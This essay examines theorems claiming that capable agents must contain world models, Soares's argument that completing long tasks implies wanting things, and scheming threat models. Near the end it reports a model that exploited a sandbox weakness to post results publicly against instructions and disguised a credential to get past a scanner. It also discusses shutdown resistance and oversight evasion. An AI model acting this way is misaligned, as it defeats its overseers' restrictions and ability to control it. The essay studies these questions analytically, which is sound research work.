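The designers of ARC-AGI-3 said that a player would have to build a model of each game. More than fifty years earlier, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved something much more general. A regulator is anything that keeps a system on course despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or an air traffic controller. Engineers often started by building a model of the system, but regarded this as one option among several. According to Conant and Ashby's summary, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", so making a model is necessary. They also concluded that the brain, since it regulates its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

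### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem itself says much less than this. It involves a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to the state, and an outcome that depends on both. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by the outcome's entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same. The proof has three steps:

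1. Suppose that in some state the regulator varies its response, and that this leads to different outcomes.
2. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. So a regulator with the lowest possible entropy produces only one outcome in each state.
3. Several responses may produce that outcome, but the regulator gains nothing by switching between them. The simplest regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

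The simplest optimal regulator's response is therefore a function of the system's state, and this is all that "model" means in the theorem.

If a garden shed's contents get wet only when it rains while the door is open, a door that is always shut keeps them dry, so the entropy is zero. The door's response is a constant function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though it carries no information about the weather. A door that shuts when it rains and opens at random on half of the dry days keeps the contents just as dry, and anyone who sees it open can tell that it isn't raining. But the definition excludes this door because its response to dry weather varies.

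Conant and Ashby knew that their claim depended heavily on the definition of "model". They started with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, which everyone would call a model, and moved in small steps to maps with exaggerated mountains and then to subway maps. They found no natural point at which things stopped being models. They admitted that adjusting the definitions might seem to make "practically any assertion one likes" true, including the one in their title, but they thought they had found one case worth stating. They also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, although only unnecessarily complex ones, which contradicts the "every" in the title.

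The conclusion about the brain uses "model" in a different sense from the theorem. The theorem shows that the regulator's response depends on the state in a fixed way. The conclusion is interesting only if it means that the brain contains something it can use to work out what its surroundings are like or what they will do next.

### Making the regulator remember

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out another weakness in the proof, which assumes that the regulator can see the system's state directly and so has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that just copied the state to its output would count as a model.

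He first fixes this by giving the regulator only data from which the state can be inferred. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that infers the state and responds to it. But this still doesn't show that the regulator infers the state, since it might get from the data to the response in some other way.

In Wentworth's main repair, the regulator receives some data, stores part of the information in it, and loses the rest. It is then given one of many possible tasks and must act using only its memory and the task description. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as it can, and that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one task has a different best strategy for each. He then proves that the memory matches those probabilities one to one.

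For example, suppose a forecaster looks at the evening sky and leaves a note for a colleague, who will use it the next morning to answer a question about the weather. If the question is always whether rain is more likely than not, the note only needs a yes or no, so a sky that makes rain 60% likely and one that makes it 90% likely can get the same note. But suppose the colleague may have to accept or refuse a bet on rain at any odds. Paying 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains is a good bet at 90% and a bad one at 60%, so the two skies need different notes. Two skies that both make rain 60% likely call for the same decision on every bet, so a forecaster who wants to keep notes short will record only the chance of rain.

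If the forecaster didn't care about length, he could leave a photograph of the sky instead of a note, and the colleague could work out the chance of rain from it in the morning. So varied tasks are enough to show that the memory must contain the information, but the theorem also relies on the storage limit to show that the regulator has already extracted it.

This is a substantive claim about an internal state, the memory. A forecaster who has to answer only one question doesn't need to remember the probability. But the theorem covers only regulators that are exactly optimal and waste no storage, and a typical neural network meets neither condition. The memory is also a set of beliefs about what state the system is in. It would be a world model, able to predict how the system responds to actions, only if the "state" included facts about how the system works.

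### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems, have produced many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. But in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret *every* successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly when it senses something. Their theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and it doesn't require the regulator to be simple or to see the whole environment.

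A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose a room warms one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on if it reads 19° or less, turns it off if it reads 21° or more, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 19° with the heater on, the temperature repeats the cycle 19, 20, 21, 20 indefinitely. An observer can say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19° or 20°, and when the heater is off, it believes the room is at 20° or 21°.

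These beliefs update correctly. If the room is at 19° or 20° and the heater is on, the next reading must be 20° or 21°. If it is 21°, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief includes 21°. If it is 20°, the thermostat stays on, and its belief returns to "19° or 20°". That belief does not retain the exact reading, which Virgo and colleagues allow.

The general construction is just as simple. It lists every combination of regulator state and environment state from which the system stays within the desired range forever. For each regulator state, it attributes to the regulator the belief that the environment is in one of the states listed with that regulator state. These beliefs never become false, because combinations on the list lead only to combinations on the list.

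We learn very little about the regulator itself from this theorem. Virgo and colleagues prove that a system regulates successfully if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs of this kind, according to which its goal is met and will stay met. They describe the attributed beliefs and goals as the original lists of states "in disguise". Saying that the thermostat has a model in this sense therefore only restates that it keeps the room between 19° and 21°.

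The observer also chooses what counts as the agent and what its goal is, and several interpretations are often possible. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They describe models as something observers impose on a system, but add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

Virgo and colleagues' most extreme example is a doorstop. It has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, whatever happens to the door. A detective, who rules out suspects as the clues come in, is at the other extreme. The theorem applies to both, but only the detective's beliefs depend on the evidence. The thermostat is somewhere in between, since knowing that its heater is on rules out 21°. How much a regulator's state reveals about its environment is a fact about the regulator and its surroundings, and people could be wrong about it. Virgo and colleagues say much of this remains to be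 worked out. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designers have to start by building a model.

Economists and decision theorists have a much older way of attributing beliefs. Representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, show that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, it behaves as if it had particular beliefs and were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. *General agents contain world models* objects that the theorems don't show what the agent has learned about its actual environment. It might even be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that picks every action at random. For example, an observer could say that the agent believes its actions make no difference, so any choice is as good as another. That belief would fit everything the agent does even if it were completely false.

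### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

The main theorem of *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, is about the environment as it really is. It opposes a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in 1991, that the world is its own best model and an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. The theorem depends on these definitions:

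- **Environment.** There are finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can see the current state, and every state is reachable from every other.
- **Goal depth, *n*.** A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action. It can also offer a choice between lists. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest list.
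- **Failure rate, δ.** For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If the best possible strategy would succeed 90% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must succeed at least 80% as often, which is 72% of the time. The definition doesn't require the robot to have beliefs, to plan or to work in any particular way. According to the theorem, anyone who knows such an agent's policy, including how it would act on any goal after any history, can calculate all of the environment's transition probabilities to within a certain error.

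The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how likely a robot's gripper is to pick up a cup, and the true probability is 0.7. We offer the robot a choice:

- Turn left, then try to pick up the cup ten times and succeed *at most* k times.
- Turn right, then try ten times and succeed *more than* k times.

It has to use the same gripping action each time, so it can't fail on purpose. All it can do is choose the more promising option, and its first turn reveals which one it has chosen. With a success rate of 0.7, the chances are:

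| k | At most k successes (left) | More than k successes (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% |

As k increases, an optimal robot turns right until k is 6 and left from 7 onwards. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. (It would switch at the same point if the true probability were 0.68 or 0.72, so ten attempts give only a rough estimate.)

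A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot can choose an option that is at least half as likely to work as the other. It could turn left for the first time at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. It still can't turn left at 5, because 15% is much less than half of 85%.

Using more attempts makes the estimate more precise but requires a deeper goal. Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for getting into position and gripping and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more. Ten attempts therefore have a depth of 21. For a transition probability P and an estimate P̂, the theorem guarantees that

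|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 when *n* is 11, which corresponds to five attempts. The estimate could then be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, which is a very poor model. When *n* is 201, or 100 attempts, the error is at most 0.056. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the agent would have to meet the condition for goals with 6,251 subgoals.

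Greater goal depth can also offset a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 16,001 must still have a model accurate to within 0.056.

The model may leave out rare events. Suppose an event happens once in every 1,000 attempts. With δ = 0.2 and *n* = 201, the permitted error is about 0.0035, more than three times the event's probability, so the agent could act as if the event never happened. This matters for safety because the worst accidents are often rare.

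### Agents that only need the next step

A successful agent need not have a "model" in this sense. The paper proves in its second theorem that if an agent's goals all concern what happens immediately after its next action, its policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

Suppose a lamp has two buttons that are equally likely to turn it on. An agent that always presses the left button acts optimally whether the buttons work 1% or 99% of the time, so nobody could work out from its policy how often they work. In general, such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and it can know this without knowing how likely any action is to work.

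This is strong evidence that the main claim isn't trivial. The claim describes the capacity without mentioning success at goals, and some possible agents lack that capacity, including some that do their own job perfectly. (The second theorem shows only that the success of an agent with only immediate goals is no evidence that it has a model. The agent could still have one.) The result also explains why a model becomes necessary when it does. An agent choosing between one success now and a long series of successes and failures later has to compare quantities, so ranking actions is no longer enough.

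### The experiment

The researchers tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible results in a given state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents at each amount. They then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the transition probabilities from each agent's choices alone.

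For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10 to 0.034 with goals of depth up to 50. It then levelled off at 0.031, even at depths of up to 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. These limits probably reflect the agents' limited experience rather than a flaw in the method. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts gives an average error of about 0.03.

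All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still worked well because their failure rate was low on average. That is encouraging for using the method on real agents, which will also fail at some goals.

But each of these agents built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The extraction method had no access to this model, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from the choices of an agent known to have one. It doesn't test the more controversial prediction that an agent trained without a model will acquire one anyway.

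### What kind of model this is

The theorem shows that the information is in the agent's policy, but it doesn't identify any internal state that holds it. If the robot looked up every action in a table, as Block's machine looks up its replies, its policy would still contain a world model in the theorem's sense, even though the robot would never predict anything. The paper says that it proves only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning, and that it makes no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

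The transition probabilities affect what the system does, unlike a word recovered from the ripples in a pond. If the gripper worked half as often, a robot would have to choose differently to still meet the condition. Whether the agent holds this information in a separate part that it consults is a question about its internal workings, which researchers study by looking at a network's activations.

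We can also underestimate an agent's model if we judge it by the agent's policy, for example when the model is accurate but the agent plans badly. Leela's lost checkmates were a case of this.

The model also leaves out some facts about causes. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on in the same time step. The transition probabilities don't show whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light, and an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing. If someone cut the wire between them, the agent would need to know which one triggers the other. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Coping with new environments therefore requires more knowledge than coping with new goals.

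If we instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, rather than in reality, the same method recovers that model, including any mistakes in it. This could help researchers find out what an agent believes, with weaker assumptions than Savage's. But it can't show that an agent must have a model, because it assumes that the agent has one.

### Agents that toss coins or can't see

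The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows what state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Random choice makes the proof harder because an agent can hedge. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between left and right, it succeeds exactly half the time, whatever the gripper's success rate. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the robot always achieves at least half of the best possible rate. An agent that knows nothing can therefore keep its failure rate on these goals to 0.5, and Cifuentes's proof requires δ to be less than 0.5. His guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts, it allows an error of about 0.087 instead of 0.056.

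For agents that don't choose at random, he also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The agent only has to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, rather than count successes over many attempts. Suppose the gripper works 20% of the time. An optimal robot will prefer seven failures in a row, which have a 21% chance, to one success, but it will prefer one success to eight failures in a row, which have only a 17% chance. From these two choices, an observer can work out that the gripper's success rate is between 0.188 and 0.203.

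The theorem still holds if every state looks exactly the same to the agent, so even an agent that never knows where it is must know how its world works. Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive. It holds because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually get into the right position and perform the right action as many times as the goal requires, without ever realising it. So its only real decision is the first one, between the two options, and it needs the probability to choose well.

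This shows that the information has to be in the policy, but not that the agent could have learned it. If every state looks the same, the agent can't learn the transition probabilities from experience. It would need a designer to supply them, or a lot of luck. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent has to achieve its goals quickly, and that it fails if the goals are about what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. If everything looks the same, an agent with goals of that kind doesn't need to know anything about the world beyond its observations.

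### Does a capable agent meet the conditions?

Cifuentes's explanation also shows how much the original theorem depends on its choice of goals. He points out that the goals in his proof involve nothing about the world except the one probability the observer is trying to find. The agent only has to understand the arithmetic for deciding which option is more likely. The either-or goals in effect test the agent on transition probabilities, so it is less surprising that it needs to know them to succeed.

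People who are good at many things might fail this quiz. An experienced driver can reach thousands of destinations without knowing how often a particular traffic light is green. If asked to choose whether the light would be green on at most 49 of 100 visits or on more than 49, the driver might well choose badly. The theorem would then not apply to the driver, however capable they were. So the title's claim about "general agents" is true if being general includes succeeding at goals like these, but the theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary competence includes that.

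A defender can reply that ordinary planning involves similar comparisons. A driver choosing between a short route with an unreliable bridge and a long route without one has to weigh the same kind of probability, and the driver's choices over enough different journeys would reveal roughly how reliable they think the bridge is. The paper suggests that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough to prove the result. That seems likely, but somebody would have to show it for the tasks people actually give AI systems, in environments with far more than 20 states.

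The same condition limits what the theorem can rule out. If nobody can learn accurate transition probabilities for some part of the world, such as a stock market, the theorem implies that no agent can be trained to guarantee a low failure rate on long goals there. The theorem still allows an agent to make money or do damage by succeeding at some of those goals some of the time.

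## Must a system that completes long tasks want something?

The agents in the world-model theorems receive their goals from somebody else. A more contentious claim is that a system can't complete long, difficult tasks unless it wants something itself. The claim matters for safety because a system that wants something might resist people who try to correct it or switch it off.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a version of the claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Language models were then bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Some people took this as evidence against the prediction that AI systems would behave like agents with goals. Soares replied that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact", so models that got better at long tasks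 would also start to want things.

### Wanting in the behaviorist sense

Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings or internal states. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

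His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Long tasks take place in a large world that keeps producing surprises, so a system has to revise its plans as it goes.
2. If each surprise sent the system off after something new, it would not reliably reach the target it started with.
3. So a system that succeeds must keep returning to some target and finding ways around whatever is in the way.
4. That is what wanting means, in the behaviorist sense.

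Soares remarks that the connection feels "almost tautological" to him. With this definition it nearly is, because the outcome and the capacity both consist of reaching a target despite many obstacles. Only the first step, which is about tasks rather than systems, could be false. For example, printing the first trillion prime numbers takes a long time but involves no surprises, so a program can do it without changing its plan.

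The post also varies in how strong a claim it makes. The title says only that success at these tasks correlates with wanting, which allows exceptions. The text says that to imagine success without more wanting is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". It would be a contradiction if the claim were true by definition, but calling it an extreme surprise is a claim about probability, which needs evidence.

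Soares adds that the system need not want what its developers trained it to want. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to pass on as many of their genes as possible. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had wanted other things, such as good meals and friends, that used to go along with having descendants. Here, what a creature wants depends on what it would do in situations that haven't come up yet. This claim goes well beyond observed success, so it is no longer close to a tautology.

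He is worried because he concludes from this that a system good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle if it were pursuing something its developers didn't intend.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that language models already met the definition, in a way that worried nobody. If someone asks a model how to achieve X, it suggests a method, then a way around any obstacle that appears. If the model is connected to tools, it will often achieve X. But anyone who would prefer Y can just ask for Y.

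Christiano thinks the important question is what a system does when the request changes. A system that is good at finding the action that would produce the most X might keep pursuing X when someone asks it about Y. Or it might be good at predicting consequences in general, and apply that skill to whatever question it gets. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control what the system wants or to test for it, so they require a system that keeps pursuing X.

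He thought that much of the force of Soares's argument came from combining two claims:

- If people use an AI to complete a long task, then by definition the overall system wanted to complete it.
- If an AI wants something, it will undermine people's tests and safety measures.

Each claim is plausible for some meaning of "want", but the weak meaning that makes the first true by definition does not support the second, which relies on a stronger meaning.

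Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different training situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. He considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim, and he didn't think it had much to do with task length. He also thought that researchers get evidence about it every time they train a new language model, so people who had expected goal-driven agents should already have changed their minds somewhat.

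A defender of Soares replied that wanting whatever the prompt says is still wanting, even if it turns out to be perfectly safe. In the defender's view, people should first agree that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and then argue about whether they will be able to see and control what future systems want. The defender also thought it confusing to make "people can't control it" part of the definition of "wanting".

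That seems right about the word "want". But the claim about long tasks then gives little reason for alarm by itself, since everything alarming depends on the answer to the separate question. One critic said that if this was all Soares meant, it would be better to show people language-model agents achieving goals and point out that more capable ones would be frightening if their goals conflicted with ours. The defender replied that this was almost exactly how they already explained the problem.

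### Where the system ends

Suppose a short program sends a language model a description of the current situation and prompts it for the next step towards some outcome X. The program carries out the step, then repeats this with a description of the new situation. After a thousand rounds, X has happened. Did the language model want X, or did only the combination of model and program want it?

By Soares's definition, the combination of model and program wanted X. The model may have treated each request as a separate question, and it would help achieve Y just as well if someone replaced X with Y in the program. As with the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, the argument's conclusion applies to whatever achieved the outcome, which here was the combination.

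Soares had argued in an earlier comment that dividing the system up doesn't help much. Nobody can write a complete plan for a research project in advance, because it would have to cover every possible experimental result. It is far more compact to include something that can think about the results when they arrive. Even in chess, no adviser could hand over a full set of instructions before the first move. Somebody has to keep consulting the adviser during the game, so the adviser and whatever it is steering towards need to be safe.

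A critic accepted that the adviser has to be consulted repeatedly but questioned whether it must want the final result. The critic imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews an hour of the AI's work at a time and rates how useful it looks for the project. Training on those ratings might produce an AI that wants to do work a reviewer will approve of. The project could still succeed, much as a company can carry out a ten-year plan with employees who mostly want to please their managers this week. Another commenter replied that the company works only because its employees do want something. But employees who want to please their managers this week have much less reason to plan secretly for years, so how far into the future an AI's goals extend matters for safety.

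It also matters where the goal is in the system. Anyone can read and change a goal written as a line of text in the program, but a goal that training has put into the model's weights is much harder to find. The same critic conceded that agents would lose the advantage of written goals if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results, rather than from instructions that people wrote and understood.

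The combination can be unsafe even if its goal is readable. A model with no goals of its own could suggest disabling an alarm as the best next step towards X, and the program would disable it.

### Taking away the chessboard

Soares counts chess programs as showing a limited kind of wanting, because being able to win however the opponent moves is the same as being able to steer the board reliably into checkmate. A commenter pointed out that the program does nothing to stop you if you flip the board over or refuse to move its pieces for it. If such a program wants to win, knowing that an AI wants something tells us little about how it will behave in the real world. If the program doesn't want to win, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

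Both answers are reasonable because the definition doesn't say which obstacles count. To make it more precise, let *K* be a set of obstacles, and say that a system wants X relative to *K* if it reliably brings about X despite anything in *K*. The chess program wants checkmate relative to its opponent's moves, but not relative to somebody taking the board away.

It is trivially true that a system that reliably completes a task with obstacles *K* wants the result relative to *K*. The claim that such a system also wants the result relative to a larger set of obstacles *K′*, which includes people trying to stop it, is substantive, and the chess program is a counterexample.

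Soares could reply that chess is a special case because the rules fix all the obstacles in advance. In the real world nobody can list the obstacles, so a successful system needs a general method for dealing with them, and that method should work on people too. This is a good reason to expect such a system to be *able* to get around people. But it might not use that ability, just as a locksmith who can open any door in a building will normally leave when the owner says to.

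Steven Byrnes made a similar point in a December 2024 review of Soares's post. An AI could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and it could put integrity first whenever the two conflict. Its developers might also be able to build it so that it never wants to trick them, or people could choose not to build systems that pursue long tasks on their own. Byrnes thought the post neither answered these ideas nor showed that disaster was likely, though he saw plenty of difficulties with all of them.

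He did think it had one important insight, which is that investors complain about the same thing that relieves worried observers: AI systems don't persist with long projects. Companies are working hard to fix this, and if they succeed, the observers will have less reason to be relieved.

### Maximising some utility function

The claim that a capable system must want something can also be stated as the claim that it must maximise some utility function. Without further restrictions, this is true of every system, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, among others, have pointed out.

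The proof takes only a few lines. Let π be a system's policy, and let *h* be a complete history of what the system observes and does. Define

u(h) = 1 if every action in *h* is one that π could have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises *u*. A delivery robot that drives in circles until its battery runs out is maximising a utility function that gives 1 to doing exactly that. Nobody can use this function to predict the robot's behaviour, because writing it down requires already knowing everything the robot will do.

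The claim gains content if utility can depend only on the state that things end up in, and not on how they got there. Suppose an airline passenger pays $1 to move from a window seat to an aisle seat, another $1 to move to a middle seat, and another $1 to get the window seat back. If these choices maximise a utility function of the passenger's seat and money, each swap must have increased it:

u(window, $10) < u(aisle, $9) < u(middle, $8) < u(window, $7)

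So the passenger would have to prefer the window seat and $7 to the same seat and $10. If we also assume that people prefer more money to less, no utility function of this kind fits. A utility function that depends on the whole history fits easily, because the passenger might enjoy changing seats.

The argument depends partly on the assumption about money. A function that gives every state the same score still depends only on the state, yet every possible behaviour maximises it. To say something informative, one has to specify in advance which features of the world the system cares about and check that it cares about the same ones in different situations.

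This restricted claim is much closer to what people worry about. A system that cares only about how the world ends up has a reason to prevent a shutdown that would lead to a worse result. But a system can complete long tasks while caring about other things too. Byrnes's AI that wants to act with integrity cares about what it does along the way as well as the result, so its utility function must depend on its actions. Allowing this kind of dependence makes the unrestricted claim trivial, but it is also necessary for describing some of the systems that people would most like to build.

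### Predictions with dates

One commenter responded to the words "extreme surprise" by asking Soares for predictions that could turn out wrong, and offered some:

- By 1 December 2025, AI systems would be able to write novels that did at least as well as a random novel from a typical American bookstore, according to readers who didn't know which was which, or to AI judges that usually agreed with human ones. The commenter gave this a 70% chance.
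- If so, there was an 85% chance that this would be possible with systems that were basically as "tool-like" as GPT-4.

Together these predictions imply about a 60% chance (0.7 × 0.85) of good novels from AI systems that don't want things in any worrying sense. The date has passed, but it isn't clear whether anyone ran the contest. The second prediction couldn't have settled the argument anyway, because the commenter admitted having no measure of "tool-like" that Soares would accept.

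Another commenter thought the disagreement was almost entirely about how to define "tool-like", and that a proper definition would take several scientific breakthroughs. The person who had made the predictions was willing to settle for less, such as asking a random group of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. The same person asked how Soares could tell that GPT models *didn't* want much if nobody knew what to look for. The question is fair, because Soares treats the models' lack of want-like behaviour as obvious, so it should be possible to say what would count as more want-like behaviour.

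Someone in the same discussion quoted an earlier prediction by Soares about the next generation of models. If developers trained one only on text from before 1990 and asked it what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect it to come up with the indirect answers that later researchers proposed, such as working out what people would want if they knew more. The prediction is clear, but it is about how deeply a model can think, and neither success nor failure would show whether the model wants anything.

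### Long tasks in 2026

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, so there is now more evidence to compare with the argument. It involves at least three different claims about a system that completes them:

- It keeps going despite the problems that the task itself presents.
- It also keeps going despite restrictions that people have placed on it.
- It has a goal that stays the same when people give it different instructions.

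*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it would succeed about half the time. METR times human experts on most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, and runs an agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warns that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

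This result bears on the claim that the system keeps going despite problems in the task. One long task METR describes is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent that completes it has to keep returning to its target, which is enough to count as wanting relative to those obstacles. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Success on the self-contained tasks doesn't show what the agent would do if somebody changed the goal halfway through or tried to switch the agent off.

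The 16 hours are the time a human expert would need. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster, so the figure doesn't mean that the model stuck to a goal for 16 hours. The model is also not very reliable at that length, with a 50% chance of success. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, an agent using that model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, which suggests that its persistence depended heavily on the kind of task. METR also combines each model with a program that gives it tools and keeps calling it, so the result measures the model and the program together.

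OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides more direct evidence about restrictions. It describes a model that OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, they stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

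In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public website. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results. Earlier models had given up when access was blocked.

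In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

This supports Soares's expectation that a system built for long tasks will treat people's restrictions as obstacles. A chess program shows that a system can persist in a task without treating restrictions that way, but this model did. The evidence is limited to a developer's account of a single model. The newer model probably also differed from earlier ones in more than the length of the tasks it could do, so the comparison can't distinguish Soares's explanation from Christiano's, which puts more weight on reward and general competence.

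Forgetting may explain some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits for longer. A model that had lost track of the instruction about Slack would have had no reason to avoid GitHub. But forgetting can't explain why the model spent an hour getting through a barrier that was still there, or why it disguised a credential to get it past a scanner it had just described.

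Neither case shows that the model had a goal of its own that would survive a change of instructions. OpenAI describes the unwanted actions as steps taken "in pursuit of the user's goal", and the contest's instructions came from text the model was given to read. That fits Christiano's picture, in which the target comes from the prompt. But this is less reassuring than he suggested, because the model did what a person had told it not to do, so choosing a system's target evidently doesn't guarantee control over how the system pursues it.

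OpenAI paused access to the model, and its account doesn't mention the model trying to prevent this. That is weak evidence that the model didn't mind, since it may have had no warning and no way to stop the pause. A better test would give the same model many unrelated tasks and look for something it pursued in all of them. Publishing a result and copying other systems' solutions look like different goals, but a model that wanted high scores, as Christiano would expect, might do both. To test for that, OpenAI would need tasks in which doing what the user asked lowers the score.

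## What threat models say a dangerous system must be able to do

OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions fairly openly, and in one case told the user that it was getting past a scanner. Safety researchers worry more about scheming, in which a system hides its aims and waits for a chance to gain power. Two detailed accounts of this threat model describe what a system would need in order to scheme.

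Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a narrow definition. A schemer performs well in training because it expects this to bring power to itself or other AIs later. He lists three prerequisites:

- **Situational awareness.** The model understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the world works.
- **Beyond-episode goals.** The model cares about what happens after the current episode, which is the period over which training pushes it to get good results.
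- **A power strategy.** The model believes that getting high reward now will give it or other AIs more power, and that this will serve its later goals.

Carlsmith estimated a 25% chance that standard training would produce a schemer, assuming the model was goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than humans.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* defines scheming more broadly, as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", whether or not the system is in training. The main requirement is an ability the paper calls scheming reasoning. Given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, the system must be able to realise that somebody with opposing goals oversees it, and that it should play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or change the overseers' goals. It must then be able to act on that conclusion.

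### What the definition includes

Some of these requirements are trivial. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users only to get a good rating for the current conversation. It may be pretending to be better behaved than it is, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it a schemer, because it isn't doing so to gain power later. No discovery about this chatbot could refute the claim that schemers want power, since wanting power is part of how he defines the word.

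Whether a schemer needs beyond-episode goals depends on the definition. An office assistant might pick up an unwanted aim from a document, hide it for an afternoon and lose it when the conversation ends. The broader definition can count this assistant as a schemer because it includes scheming that starts during deployment, but Carlsmith's excludes it if it cares about nothing beyond that afternoon. So "a schemer must have goals that outlast the episode" is true by definition in Carlsmith's account and false in the broader one. Under the broader account, the most worrying schemers would still probably have the same goals in every conversation, since otherwise the danger would be limited to particular deployments.

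The power strategy requires only that a model believe scheming would benefit it. Carlsmith considers models that are wrong about this, and they would still be schemers. As in Stroud's objection, the belief is enough even if it is false. A system can therefore scheme without any real prospect of gaining power.

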